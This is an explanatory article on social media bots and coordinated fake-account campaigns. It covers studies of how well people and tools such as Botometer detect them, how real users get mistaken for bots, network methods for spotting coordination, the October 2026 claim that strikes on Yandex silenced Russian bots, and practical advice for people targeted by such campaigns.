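|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 35: 0.34 (61 people) | 35 and over: 0.57 (25) |
| English | Native speakers: 0.52 (49) | Others: 0.15 (37) |
| Education | Master's or higher: 0.07 (72) | Bachelor's or lower: 0.54 (14) |
| Gender | Men: 0.45 (65) | Women: 0.44 (21) |
| Twitter | Users: 0.50 (57) | Non-users: 0.35 (29) |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the education result is weak evidence that a degree makes people gullible, because one of the two groups had only 14 people. The scores also don't fit together as averages, since the education figures imply an overall average of about 0.15 and the gender figures about 0.45. Either the researchers calculated group scores in some other way or one of the rows contains an error. The advantage of native speakers is more plausible because the bots discussed American politics in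 English.

Participants did not improve over the five days. Nobody told them whether their reports were right, and practice seems to teach very little without that feedback. In *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, Kenny and colleagues (2023) found gains from informative help and training, but not from a warning alone.

Accounts reported by several people were more likely to be bots than those reported by one. Bots made up 26 percent of all accounts on the site, 47 percent of those reported once, 63 percent of those reported twice and 86 percent of those reported four times, though only seven accounts were in the last group. Participants never reported three-quarters of the accounts, including 38 bots. Asking a few other people to look at an account independently is therefore worthwhile, but an account nobody has reported may still be a bot.

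### What detection software can add

Botometer was the best-known program that ordinary people could use. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), written by its developers, introduces it to researchers. They trained it on accounts that people had already labelled as bot or human. When a user entered a Twitter name, the program collected the account's recent activity and contacts and calculated about a thousand features, including wording, emotional tone, timing and network structure. It then returned a score that Elmas describes as running from 0 (like a human) to 1 (like a bot). There was no official cut-off, but users conventionally read scores of 0.8 and above as confidently bot-like. Of the accounts people looked up, 16.5 percent scored that high and 31.5 percent scored 0.2 or below, so the scores often contradicted users' suspicions.

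Critics thought that Botometer still flagged far too many real people as bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reported that it misclassified 10.5 percent of NASA-related accounts as bots. It had also given bot-like scores to the news agency Reuters and the official account of the US president. If the 10.5 percent false-alarm rate applied to all human accounts and 5 percent of accounts were bots, two in three accounts marked as bots would be human, even if Botometer caught every bot.

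Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, reply that a few public figures' accounts, often run by media teams, don't represent ordinary users. They also object that the critics counted agencies' accounts as human even when these post headlines automatically, while many detectors treat any partly automated account as a bot. They concede that many detectors learn from outdated examples, and they recommend checking a sample of results by hand. Two of them, Yang and Menczer, helped develop Botometer.

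Their point about definitions is fair and explains the Reuters score. But it also shows why the score is a poor guide for most users, who want to know whether an account is deceiving them.

Botometer's scores seem to give some information about whether an account is fake. When Elmas checked a sample of 5,000 accounts in August 2026, X had suspended a larger share of the high-scoring accounts than of the low-scoring ones, with rates from 6.5 to 23.3 percent across the range of scores. Suspension doesn't prove that an account is automated, and Elmas works at the Indiana University observatory that runs Botometer, but the comparison doesn't depend on Botometer's own labels.

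Botometer depended on free access to Twitter's data. When Twitter restricted that access in 2023, checks fell from about 520 a day in June to none by early July. The developers' notice, OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, says that the version released in June 2024 relies on scores based on data collected before June 2023. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves, which few ordinary users could do. An account opened after the data was collected has no archived score, and an older account that has changed hands since then still has its previous owner's score.

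Platforms have the data to combine detection software with user reports. La Gatta and colleagues found that people and programs tended to catch different bots. Software alone caught 67.5 percent of the bots, and 83.1 percent of the accounts it marked were bots. Adding human reports, weighted by each reporter's record, raised the share of marked accounts that were bots to 87.1 percent, while the share of bots caught stayed the same. The researchers report a higher combined score, 0.80, for another method, but they also report that it caught 75 percent of bots and was right about 74 percent of the accounts it marked. A score that combines those two numbers can't be higher than both, so this result looks like a mistake.

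The programs had trained on accounts from the same experiment, an advantage no platform would have at the start of a new campaign. Before that training they did much worse, and one marked every account as a bot. It was right 51 percent of the time, so about half the accounts in the comparison were bots, although bots were only 26 percent of the site. If the combined method were used where 5 percent of accounts are bots, roughly one in four of the accounts it marked would be a bot, compared with one in five for software alone. That would help a moderator decide which accounts to look at first, but would not justify removing accounts automatically.

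## How real people come to be taken for bots

When fake accounts are a small minority, most of the accounts that an alert user suspects of being bots will belong to real people. People make this worse when they overestimate the number of bots or expect to find them mainly among people they disagree with.

### How many bots people expect

In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan, Yang and colleagues asked 964 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, what percentage of social media accounts were bots. Participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as "human" or "bot". Without being told whether they were right, they then answered the same questions again.

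| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Influence of bots on the average user (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Share wanting the strictest rules on bots | 27.1% | 38.6% |

The last row covers only the 656 people in the second of the study's two experiments.

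Even the first estimate is more than twice researchers' earlier estimate of 9 to 15 percent for Twitter. Some of the gap may arise because people use "bot" loosely, or because they judge by the number of posts instead of accounts.

The increase after the task is harder to interpret because the study had no control group. Everybody did the task and answered twice, so the change could have come from seeing the bots or from being asked again after thinking about the subject. Also, half of the 20 profiles were bots, so anyone who generalised from them would have raised their estimate.

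The fall in confidence may not have been a bad thing, since confidence before the task explained only about 1 percent of the differences in accuracy, and people who became more confident during it tended to do worse. Participants who lost confidence, or who came to think that bots had more influence on others, were more likely to want stricter rules. These effects were small, and changes in people's estimates of how many bots there were did not predict changes in the rules they wanted.

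People who overestimate how many accounts are bots will be too confident in their suspicions. In a forum where 5 percent of accounts are fake, if a user were as accurate as the average participant in Kats and Sharif's experiment, 12 percent of the accounts they suspected would be fake. If the same user believed that 32 percent of the forum's accounts were fake, they would expect 55 percent of their suspicions to be correct.

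### Suspecting the other side

Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, asked 491 Americans to rate political tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Democrats rated conservative tweets 4.39 on average, while Republicans rated them 3.82. Republicans rated liberal tweets 3.69 on average, while Democrats rated them 3.17.

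Known campaigns in 2016 mostly favoured the conservative side, so a Democrat who suspects conservative tweets more than liberal ones is not necessarily biased. But Democrats and Republicans rated the same tweets, so differences between the tweets can't explain why the two groups disagreed.

Another experiment mixed tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency with tweets real people posted on the same dates. The researchers called the Russian accounts bots, although the agency employed people to write for it. Participants rated the Russian tweets 4.26 and the others 3.29 on average, so they could partly tell them apart. The two parties' ratings differed by about a third of a point for both kinds of tweet, so politics affected people's judgement only about a third as much as the tweets' real origin did.

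Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Not our kind of crowd!*, found a similar bias when 619 Americans judged whole profiles. From the statistical model in the appendix to *Not Our Kind of Crowd!*, one can work out how often a typical participant mistook a real person for a bot:

| Participant | Real person who supports Democrats | Real person who supports Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 15% | 33% |
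| Republican | 26% | 22% |

Democrats were more than twice as likely to mistake a real person for a bot when that person was a political opponent rather than an ally, while the difference among Republicans was small. The model covers only six real profiles, so one unusually bot-like Republican could account for some of this pattern. The reported 41,700 observations are also far more than 618 people could have produced by judging six profiles once each, so the model's narrow margins of error may be unreliable.

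Participants were much less willing to engage with profiles they believed were bots, but whether a profile really was a bot made no significant difference. They were evidently trying to avoid bots, but they mistook some real people for bots and avoided them instead.

*You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) describes earlier work by Wischnewski and others in which only the more experienced Twitter users were more likely to take accounts with opposing views for bots. The earlier researchers suspected that these users sometimes said "bot" simply to show that they disagreed.

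### "Bot" as an insult

Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot" and trained a program to identify bot accusations among them. It found more than 9 million. On average, accusations made up about 17 percent of each year's replies before 2017 and 46 percent from 2017 on.

The meaning of "bot" changed as well. Up to 2016, the words accusers used most like "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In the early years, people often accused accounts that posted the same thing repeatedly, including companies that sent every unhappy customer the same reply. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about politics. In a sample of 2,670 exchanges between Americans, most accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right,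 though people on the left also accused one another fairly often.

The researchers ran Botometer on 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. More scored as human than as automated, and accounts accused before 2017 had much more bot-like scores than those accused later. From 2017 on, an account's score was almost uncorrelated with the number of people who had accused it (rank correlation 0.08).

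These scores probably understate how accurate the accusers were. In over a third of the direct accusations, the accused account or its post had disappeared before the researchers collected their data, which would exclude any bots that Twitter had already suspended. Botometer could also miss troll accounts run by hand, so someone who wrote "Russian bot" may have correctly spotted a deceptive account that wasn't automated.

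Assenmacher and colleagues did not collect the replies to accusations, so their study doesn't measure how often an accusation ends an argument. Some arguments do continue, since one large group of posts in 2021 came from people calling each other bots. But an accuser who has decided that the other person is a bot has no reason to answer their point.

### Whom people check in private

Some people who suspect an account look it up before saying anything. Elmas analysed the records of the website of Botometer, a bot-detection tool, from September 2020 to June 2023. Excluding bulk queries, which came mostly from researchers and software, the records contained 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts. They don't include people's reasons for checking an account.

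People's stereotype of a bot is a new account with few followers and a name ending in digits. The accounts they checked were different.

| | Checked accounts | Active accounts in general |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| No more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median number of posts | 6,461 | 3,993 |

Names ending in digits were barely more common among accounts that people checked for being bots than among other accounts. Terms about politics, cryptocurrency or promotion were much more common among the checked accounts. Fans of Korean pop music, who post a lot and often repeat themselves, were among the least checked.

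This suggests that people suspect an account more for what it argues than for how automated its behavior seems. But users can check only the accounts they come across, and accounts with more followers reach more people. Botometer's users were also mostly interested in English-language accounts, and Elmas points out that they may seldom have seen Korean pop fans.

Botometer also let users say what they thought an account was. Of 5,710 responses, 62 percent were "human". Most of the explanations came from people who said the account was their own or that they knew its owner. People who choose to respond are not a typical sample, but the responses show that real users went to the site to insist that they, or people they knew, were not bots.

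#### Why several suspicious people are better than one

About 85 percent of the accounts were checked only once, and their median bot score was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the 530 accounts checked at least 50 times. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3 percent of the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on a single day, compared with an estimated 12.9 percent of checked accounts in general. The difference remained after Elmas allowed for followers, number of posts, political content and bot score.

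One person's suspicion may come from a bad mood or a political dislike, but several people are less likely to make the same mistake independently. Suppose again that 5 percent of accounts are fake and that each judge is as accurate as the average participant in Kats and Sharif's experiment. An account that one judge suspects has a 12 percent chance of being fake. If two judges independently suspect it, the chance is 26 percent, and if four do, it is 71 percent.

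The calculation works only if the judges decide separately and everyone who looked is counted. If a popular account has thousands of readers and 23 percent of them suspect it, hundreds of people will call a real person a bot. The most people to check one account in a single day was 217, who looked up Elon Musk on 5 August 2022. Because the share of viewers who are suspicious is what matters, asking four people privately is more useful than counting accusations under a post.

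Political disagreement can also give a whole group the same bias. When four members of one party suspect an opponent of being a bot, their judgment may be little more reliable than one member's, especially if they have read one another's comments. This may help explain why public accusations were a poor guide to bot scores in the Twitter study. The private checks were a better guide, but only at the extremes. Across all the accounts in the Botometer records, the rank correlation between the number of checks and the bot score was 0.05.

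### How false suspicion can serve a campaign

Mistaking real people for bots distorts people's view of which side is in the majority, even when there are no fake accounts. Suppose 55 Republicans and 45 Democrats, all real people, are in a discussion. A Democrat who made errors at the rates in the table from Lüders and colleagues would dismiss about 18 of the Republicans and 7 of the Democrats as bots. That would leave 37 Republicans and 38 Democrats, so the Democrat would no longer see a Republican majority.

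A campaign that wants to make a majority look smaller can benefit when people think its opponents are bots, even without writing any comments. It can also benefit from being caught. If fake accounts have joined the supporters of a real cause, exposing them gives the cause's opponents an excuse to ignore its real supporters.

People take a post much less seriously once they think a bot wrote it. In their last experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues showed 500 Americans a tweet praising a politician from the other party, either Joe Biden or the Republican senator Ted Cruz. They randomly told participants that either a human or a bot had posted it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who believed a human had posted it rated how seriously they took it at 3.50 on average, compared with 2.12 in the bot group. Trust in its message was also lower in the bot group, at 1.72 compared with 3.02. The bot group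 had also seen an example of many bots posting the identical tweet at once, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of coordinated posting.

The bot group was right to discount the tweet as a sign of what people think. But a sound argument is still sound if a bot posts it. A reader who dismisses a real person's post as a bot's misses the argument and underestimates how many people agree with it.

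Politicians and their supporters have reasons to encourage people to mistake real users for bots. The Daily Dot described what happened in 2019 after Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard attacked Kamala Harris's record as a prosecutor in a Democratic primary debate. As the hashtag #KamalaHarrisDestroyed spread, Harris's press secretary linked to a news story saying Russian propaganda was backing Gabbard. Soon the people using the hashtag were mostly discussing Russian interference. Bots may well have helped spread the hashtag, but that had no bearing on whether the criticism of Harris's record was fair.

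In October 2022 Musk asked his Twitter followers to vote on his proposal for peace between Russia and Ukraine. When the vote went against him, he blamed a "bot attack". Later that month, according to Elmas, checks of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts surged, including checks of the account of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president. The surge also coincided with a new dispute between Musk and Ukrainian officials, so his remark about bots may not have caused it. Bots could have voted in the poll, but Podolyak was a real person who had publicly opposed the plan.

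Tools meant to expose campaigns can also encourage people to take real users for bots. In *The bot scare* (2019), the programmer Darius Kazemi complained that news organisations were misusing Hamilton 68, a website that tracked supposed propaganda accounts, and that conspiracy theorists on Twitter cited it to support almost any claim.

### How much doubt is reasonable

People have good reason to be more suspicious than they were ten years ago. The records of accusations end in 2022 and the Botometer records in June 2023, before language models made convincing fake accounts as cheap as they are now. An estimate of 32 percent may be reasonable for some places, such as the replies to a candidate in the week of a debate, even if it is far too high for a whole platform. Most people who are fooled never find out, so they may underestimate how often it happens.

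How much evidence someone needs should depend on what they plan to do with it. If *h* is the harm of treating a real person as fake and *b* is the benefit of correctly treating an account as fake, acting on a suspicion is worthwhile only when

chance that the account is fake > *h* ÷ (*h* + *b*)

A weak suspicion is enough to justify scrolling past a reply, because doing so does a real person little harm. If publicly calling someone a bot does nine times as much harm to a real person as it does good when the account is fake, the accuser should be at least 90 percent sure. Even in a thread where a quarter of the accounts were fake, the average judge's accusations would be right only 46 percent of the time.

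Doubt has gone too far when people accuse more real accounts of being fake without getting better at telling the two apart. Researchers can test for this by showing people both real and fake accounts, with a control group that answers the same questions without the exposure. They can also check whether people need less evidence to suspect an opponent than an ally. People can roughly test themselves by imagining the same profile and posting history arguing for their own side, and if the account no longer looks like a bot, their suspicion came from its politics.

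Suspicion of accounts can also lead people to disregard better evidence about the public. For example, it would have been wrong to conclude from the suspected Chinese accounts on X that opposition to American data centres was fake, because a poll the same month found that most Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

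## How to recognise and answer a coordinated crowd

A group of accounts is often easier to judge than any one of its members. There are plenty of innocent reasons why one new account might paste a slogan under a news story, but forty new accounts that paste the same slogan in the same minute must have something in common. Improving one profile doesn't hide that connection, and neither does varied, fluent text, as the fox8 network showed.

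This kind of evidence shows only that accounts are connected. They may still belong to real people, as most of the Pahlavi supporters' accounts did in the European comment investigation. Anyone who suspects a crowd is coordinated has to show that its members aren't acting independently, then rule out honest reasons why they might be acting together.

### Signs that accounts are connected

Shared text is the easiest sign of coordination to check. It is stronger evidence when the wording is long or odd, and strongest when the copies repeat a mistake. Operators can use a language model to vary the wording, so it also helps to compare links. Ten accounts that cite the same little-known website probably got it from one place, but the same inference doesn't hold for a major newspaper.

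Matching times are harder to judge by eye. Suppose two strangers each post ten times a day, at random moments in the same sixteen hours. Any one post has about a 2 percent chance of falling within a minute of one of the other person's, so they will have at least one match on about 19 percent of days. Five matches out of ten would happen about once in a million days. But a forum of 1,000 accounts contains almost 500,000 pairs, so some pair would still have five matches about every other day. Real events also cause matches, since thousands of people may post at once after a goal or during a televised debate. Matching times are persuasive evidence of coordination when the same accounts keep coinciding on different days and subjects.

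Creation dates also need to be compared with what is normal for the platform. About 9 percent of active Twitter accounts in Elmas's data were no more than 30 days old, so four or five accounts that new among 50 commenters would be normal, but 25 would not. A fast-growing platform will have more new accounts. Accounts created on the same one or two days are stronger evidence of coordination than accounts that are merely new.

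Coordinated accounts may switch subjects in the same week, for instance from football and cryptocurrency to the same foreign border dispute. Real people who take up a new subject usually keep some of their old interests and friends.

Fake accounts often like and repost one another, so it is worth checking whether the same names appear among the reactions to one post and the next. Sometimes the totals alone look wrong. Odessa Journal reported that accounts in Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation, had posted TikTok videos with ten times more likes than views. People normally see a video before liking it, so the likes were probably artificial.

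### From traces to a network of accounts

Researchers use the same signs but compare thousands of accounts at once. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of trace that independent people would seldom share, such as the exact posts they repost, the hashtags they combine or the minutes in which they are active.
2. List the traces that each account left.
3. Compare every pair of accounts and score how much their lists overlap, usually giving rare traces more weight.
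4. Draw a line between two accounts if their score is above a chosen cut-off.
5. Pick out the clusters of accounts that the lines join together.
6. Read the posts in each cluster and look for an innocent explanation.

A common way to score the overlap in step 3, leaving out the extra weight for rare traces, is

similarity = posts both accounts shared ÷ √(posts A shared × posts B shared)

If two accounts each reposted 20 posts and 18 were the same, their score is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. If two keen football fans each reposted 200 posts and 18 were the same, their score is 18 ÷ 200, or 0.09. The first pair scores higher because almost all their reposts were the same.

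The cut-off involves the same trade-off as any judgement about a single account. A low cut-off wrongly counts ordinary people with similar tastes as part of the campaign, and a high one misses operators who vary their behaviour. Software can't replace the reading in step 6, because the arithmetic treats a fan club and a bot farm the same.

A moderator can roughly check for coordination in a spreadsheet with one row per comment and columns for the text, time and account. Sorting by text groups identical comments, and sorting by time shows bursts of activity. Repeating this for several posts shows whether the same accounts keep turning up.

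### What changes in behaviour add

These methods fail when a campaign's accounts avoid doing the same thing at the same time. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how much each account's habits change from one session to the next. An operator may give accounts different texts and hours but still run them on the same routine.

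The researchers turned each account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. An account that replied, paused, posted, paused and reposted becomes p.T.r. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, images or mentions. The program then splits the strings into sessions wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour, and measures the distance between consecutive sessions.

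One of their distance measures relies on file compression. A compressed file is short when its contents repeat, so two similar sessions take up little more space together than one does alone. If C is the compressed length, then

distance = (C(both sessions together) − the smaller C) ÷ the larger C

If two sessions of 100 bytes each compress to 110 bytes together, their distance is 0.1, and if they compress to 190 bytes, it is 0.9. The program sorts an account's distances into ten bands for actions and ten for content. It then compares these 20 numbers with those of accounts whose type is already known.

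Using a different distance measure, the researchers found that human accounts mostly had distances between 0.1 and 0.3, so people's habits vary a little but seldom change drastically. Bots tended to change very little or a great deal. Accounts in the same campaign often changed in similar ways, and campaigns differed from one another.

The researchers tested their method on 32 campaigns that Twitter had identified and on the fox8 bots. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of target accounts a method finds with the share of accounts it flags that are correct.

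| Method | Average over 32 campaigns | fox8 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Matching times | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Shared reposts | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The new method scored best in 24 of the 32 campaigns. It did worse where accounts plainly copied one another. In one campaign in Spain, for example, it scored 0.81 and the repost method scored 0.98. The methods therefore complement each other, and a campaign that avoids simple copying may still be detectable from its routine.

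The average of 0.88 overstates how well the method would find a new campaign. The researchers tested each account with a program trained on the other accounts in the same campaign, so the test measures how well it finds the remaining members once most are known. The older methods don't need such examples, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. In addition, half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign. If only 5 percent of a forum's accounts belonged to a campaign, and the method caught 88 percent of them and wrongly marked 12 percent of the others, only about 28 percent of the accounts it marked would be part of the campaign.

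### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Most honest reasons for a crowd to act alike leave some evidence of their own.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Fans acting together | Look for the public call to action, and check whether the accounts have separate interests and friends when the fan subject is quiet |
| A petition or letter-writing drive | Find the template and see whether an organisation put its name to it. Some signers usually add words of their own |
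| A slogan that people copied from one another | Put the copies in order of time. A slogan usually spreads from a few people to their followers over hours, while scheduled copies appear at once among accounts with no visible links |
| A shared event, such as a match or a debate | Check whether unrelated accounts were also unusually active in those minutes |
| Newspapers or companies posting automatically | See whether the profiles name the organisation and whether its website links to them |

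None of the tests is conclusive. A campaign can publish a template under the name of a front group, and real people will sign it. But finding an open call to action shows how the crowd formed and usually removes the reason to treat the participants as fake. A crowd can also include both real and fake accounts, so proving that 30 accounts are fake doesn't settle whether the other 300 are.

### What only the platform can see

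A platform can check whether forty accounts share a device, a network address or a batch of phone numbers, and a match can come close to proving that they are coordinated. It also has the posts that operators have deleted and records of how many people saw each post. Outsiders can use only what is still public.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is supposed to narrow this gap. Holnburger (2026), of the German disinformation-monitoring organisation CeMAS, explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that Article 40 of the law lets researchers apply for platforms' public data and, under stricter conditions, internal data. In practice, platforms often turn applications down, and the procedures are slow and built around specific research projects, so they are of little use to a newsroom that needs to know the same day whether a crowd is real.

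### The claim that strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian bots

People can easily misread a public signal when they can't see inside the platforms, as a viral claim about Russian bots showed in October 2026. Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres on 8, 9 and 11 October, and within a day of the third strike, people were claiming that the attacks had silenced Russian bots among AfD, MAGA and Reform UK supporters. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told a conference in Warsaw that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer bots (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Graphika, which maps online communities, counted 6.3 million views for six of the most widely shared posts making such claims.

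The main evidence was a real chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. But that traffic comes mostly from Yandex's search-engine crawler, which stops whenever Yandex goes offline. Cloudflare was not counting accounts or posts on any social network. German fact-checkers and researchers blamed the confusion on the double meaning of "bot", and Holnburger also blamed wishful thinking. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo beside it, although the chart contained no data about the party.

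A second chart seemed to show activity around the AfD falling by 30 and then 56 percent. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted it with the words "if confirmed", and the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim. The chart didn't name a source or a platform. In *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus*, Heer (2026) quotes a fact check by the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, which found that the chart covered dates up to 15 October although it first appeared on 11 October. Other users counted posts on X containing phrases such as "Free Palestine". According to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026), researchers said that some of those graphs included an incomplete day, which always produces a drop.

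The rest of the evidence was people's impression that their feeds were calmer. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, points out that much of the apparent confirmation came from such impressions. People who have just read that the bots are gone will notice and remember a quiet evening.

#### What Graphika measured

Graphika measured activity in the communities that the posts had named. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. The Sunday total in these communities had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent over the previous 11 weeks.

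The weekly totals vary too much to show whether a small group of bots had stopped posting. Even if bots had written a tenth of the posts and then all stopped, the total would have stayed within its usual range. The number of accounts is more informative. It fell by only 15, and Graphika found that none of the named communities had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. That is good evidence against the claim that large numbers of AfD accounts had gone silent, though a handful could have.

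LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that networks it already regarded as linked to Russia kept their usual weekly rhythm after the drone strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). This is a more direct test, though it covers only the networks LetsData knew about.

Some later findings point the other way. The Ukrainian research group CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messages on three of the five topics it tracked fell on 8 and 11 October. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) described these falls as indirect signs of a partial dip. *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, an article on the Ukrainian site Texty, reported that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had recorded a sharp fall in the activity of suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram. The centre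 is a government body and Ukraine had carried out the strikes, so it had an interest in the result. Its figures may still be right, and Graphika also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces.

A fall in posting on Telegram could have another explanation, because the strikes disrupted payments, taxis, cloud computing and other services that millions of real Russians use. Some of them may have had trouble getting online or been too busy to post. To distinguish bots from these people, researchers would need to show that suspicious accounts fell silent more than ordinary Russian-speaking accounts did in the same hours. A partial dip on Telegram is compatible with Graphika's results for Western communities, and it would not show that AfD supporters were bots.

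A similar inference held up for the network that went quiet when Iran shut down its internet, so the reasoning behind the claim was not absurd. But in the Iranian case, researchers had already identified the accounts and were counting their posts. In the Yandex case, people started with a fall in something other than the accounts' posts and inferred that accounts they disliked were Russian. Many Kremlin-linked networks operate from outside Russia, as Deilmann (2026) notes in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, so a power cut at Yandex would not necessarily affect them.

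### What to do under attack

Much of the standard advice for targets comes from the experience of organisations that support them, such as PEN America, the writers' group that publishes the *Online Harassment Field Manual*. Researchers have tested some ways of answering and moderating comments, but mostly on individual abusers rather than coordinated campaigns.

#### Record, then report

The first step is to record the posts, because blocking an account or getting it removed can hide them. A useful record includes the link to each post, the date and time, the account name and a screenshot showing the surrounding thread. Operators rename accounts, so the link is more useful than the name. A moderator should export the comments before deleting any.

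A report that lists 60 accounts and when each posted the same text gives a platform's staff something to check against login data, while a report about one rude comment gives them little reason to look for a network. Threats of violence and published home addresses should also be reported to the police. This advice rests on experience and common sense, and reporting may achieve nothing.

#### Limit replies and filter

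Many platforms let users hide comments from strangers or restrict who can reply. On Instagram, people can temporarily hide comments from accounts that don't follow them or started following only recently. These settings stop a flood of comments within minutes, without users having to identify each fake account, but they also shut out real supporters who would have commented. Using them for only a day or two reduces this problem.

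Filters should be as narrow as possible. A filter for the exact sentence a campaign is pasting will hide few sincere comments. Hiding every account less than a month old would hide real newcomers as well, and patient operators would get round it with older accounts. Blocking works well against a few persistent accounts but poorly against hundreds, since operators can buy more. Shared blocklists save work, but any mistakes in a list affect everyone who uses it.

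Copied comments are hard to moderate because some of the people who paste them are sincere. A reasonable compromise is to leave one copy up, remove the rest and say publicly how many there were. Readers then still see the argument without mistaking 150 copies for 150 independent opinions. This approach follows from the experiments on perceived majorities, but those experiments did not test it.

The evidence for stating a forum's rules openly is better. J. Nathan Matias (2019) randomly assigned announcements of the rules to some of 2,190 discussions in a Reddit science community with 13 million subscribers. The announcements raised the share of newcomers who followed the rules by more than 8 percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70 percent on average. Paid operators will probably ignore the rules, but a forum under attack also needs its real members to keep talking. In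 Zhao and colleagues' survey of political communities, however, people were less willing to voice minority views where moderators removed more content. The two findings are compatible if clear rules reassure people and unexplained deletions worry them, though neither study tested that.

#### Tell colleagues

Targets often deal with an attack alone. In a 2020 survey of journalists by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 73 percent of the women who answered had experienced online violence. Only 25 percent had reported it to their employers, and 30 percent said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media. The respondents were not a random sample, so these figures can't be generalised to all women journalists, but they suggest that editors who wait for complaints will miss most attacks.

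A colleague can read and record the messages so that the target doesn't have to, and can check whether others in the newsroom are getting the same ones. People under attack are also poor judges of how many attackers there are, since 80 hostile messages feel much the same whether 80 people wrote them or three.

Attacks can silence bystanders as well. In the Pew Research Center's 2017 survey on online harassment, 27 percent of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed. The figure is self-reported and covers all online harassment, not only coordinated attacks. Still, a newsroom that supports only the target may overlook other staff and readers who have stopped commenting.

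#### Decide whether to answer

"Don't feed the trolls" is sound advice when the attackers want a quarrel and hardly anyone else is watching, because replies help a post spread. Silence does more harm when real readers are present, because those who agree with the target may feel outnumbered.

Experiments have mostly tested whether a reply changes the person who posted the abuse. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. Replies that appealed to empathy for the people attacked led users to delete more of their xenophobic messages, by 0.2 standard deviations, and to post fewer new ones over the next four weeks, by 0.1. Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. A change of 0.1 standard deviations is small, roughly enough to move an average user from the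 50th to the 54th percentile.

Experiments disagree about which replies reduce hate speech. Dominik Bär and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar experiment with 2,664 users of X, formerly Twitter. Standard messages warning of consequences reduced hate speech, although such warnings had shown no consistent effect in the earlier experiment. Replies that a language model had tailored to each post did not work and may have backfired, and neither experiment justifies leaving the replies to a chatbot.

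Both experiments depended on the person at the other end having a conscience or a reputation. A bot has neither, and a paid operator is following instructions, so a reply to a coordinated campaign can work only through its effect on the audience. The experiments did not measure that effect, or whether the targets went on posting. The closest evidence is the climate experiment described earlier. It suggests that real supportive comments should partly correct readers' distorted estimates of what the majority thinks, but it does not show how many comments that would take.

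Groups can supply those comments. Joshua Garland and colleagues (2022) analysed 180,000 political conversations on German Twitter from four years in which an organised hate group and an organised group opposing it were both active. They found that counter-speech, especially when organised, may help to curb hateful language, but they made no causal claim, since both sides were reacting to the same news. Members of the German Facebook group #ichbinhier ("I am here") go to hostile threads, write civil comments and like one another's. The network methods above would probably flag this coordination, but it differs from a troll campaign because members use their own accounts and mark their comments with the group's hashtag. A target who asks friends for help should ask them to be equally open and to write in their own words.

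Who replies for a newsroom also seems to matter. Natalie Stroud and colleagues (2015) ran a field experiment on 70 political posts on a local television station's Facebook page and found that comments were less uncivil when a recognisable reporter joined in than when nobody from the station did.

One calm answer that readers can easily find is usually better than 50 replies to individual accounts. It should correct any false claim and link to the evidence. If it mentions the campaign, it should stick to what anyone can check, for example that 150 comments used the same sentence within two minutes. It shouldn't attribute the comments to anyone unless somebody has established who was behind them. It also shouldn't call everyone on that side a bot, because some readers will sincerely hold the same opinion and might still be persuaded.

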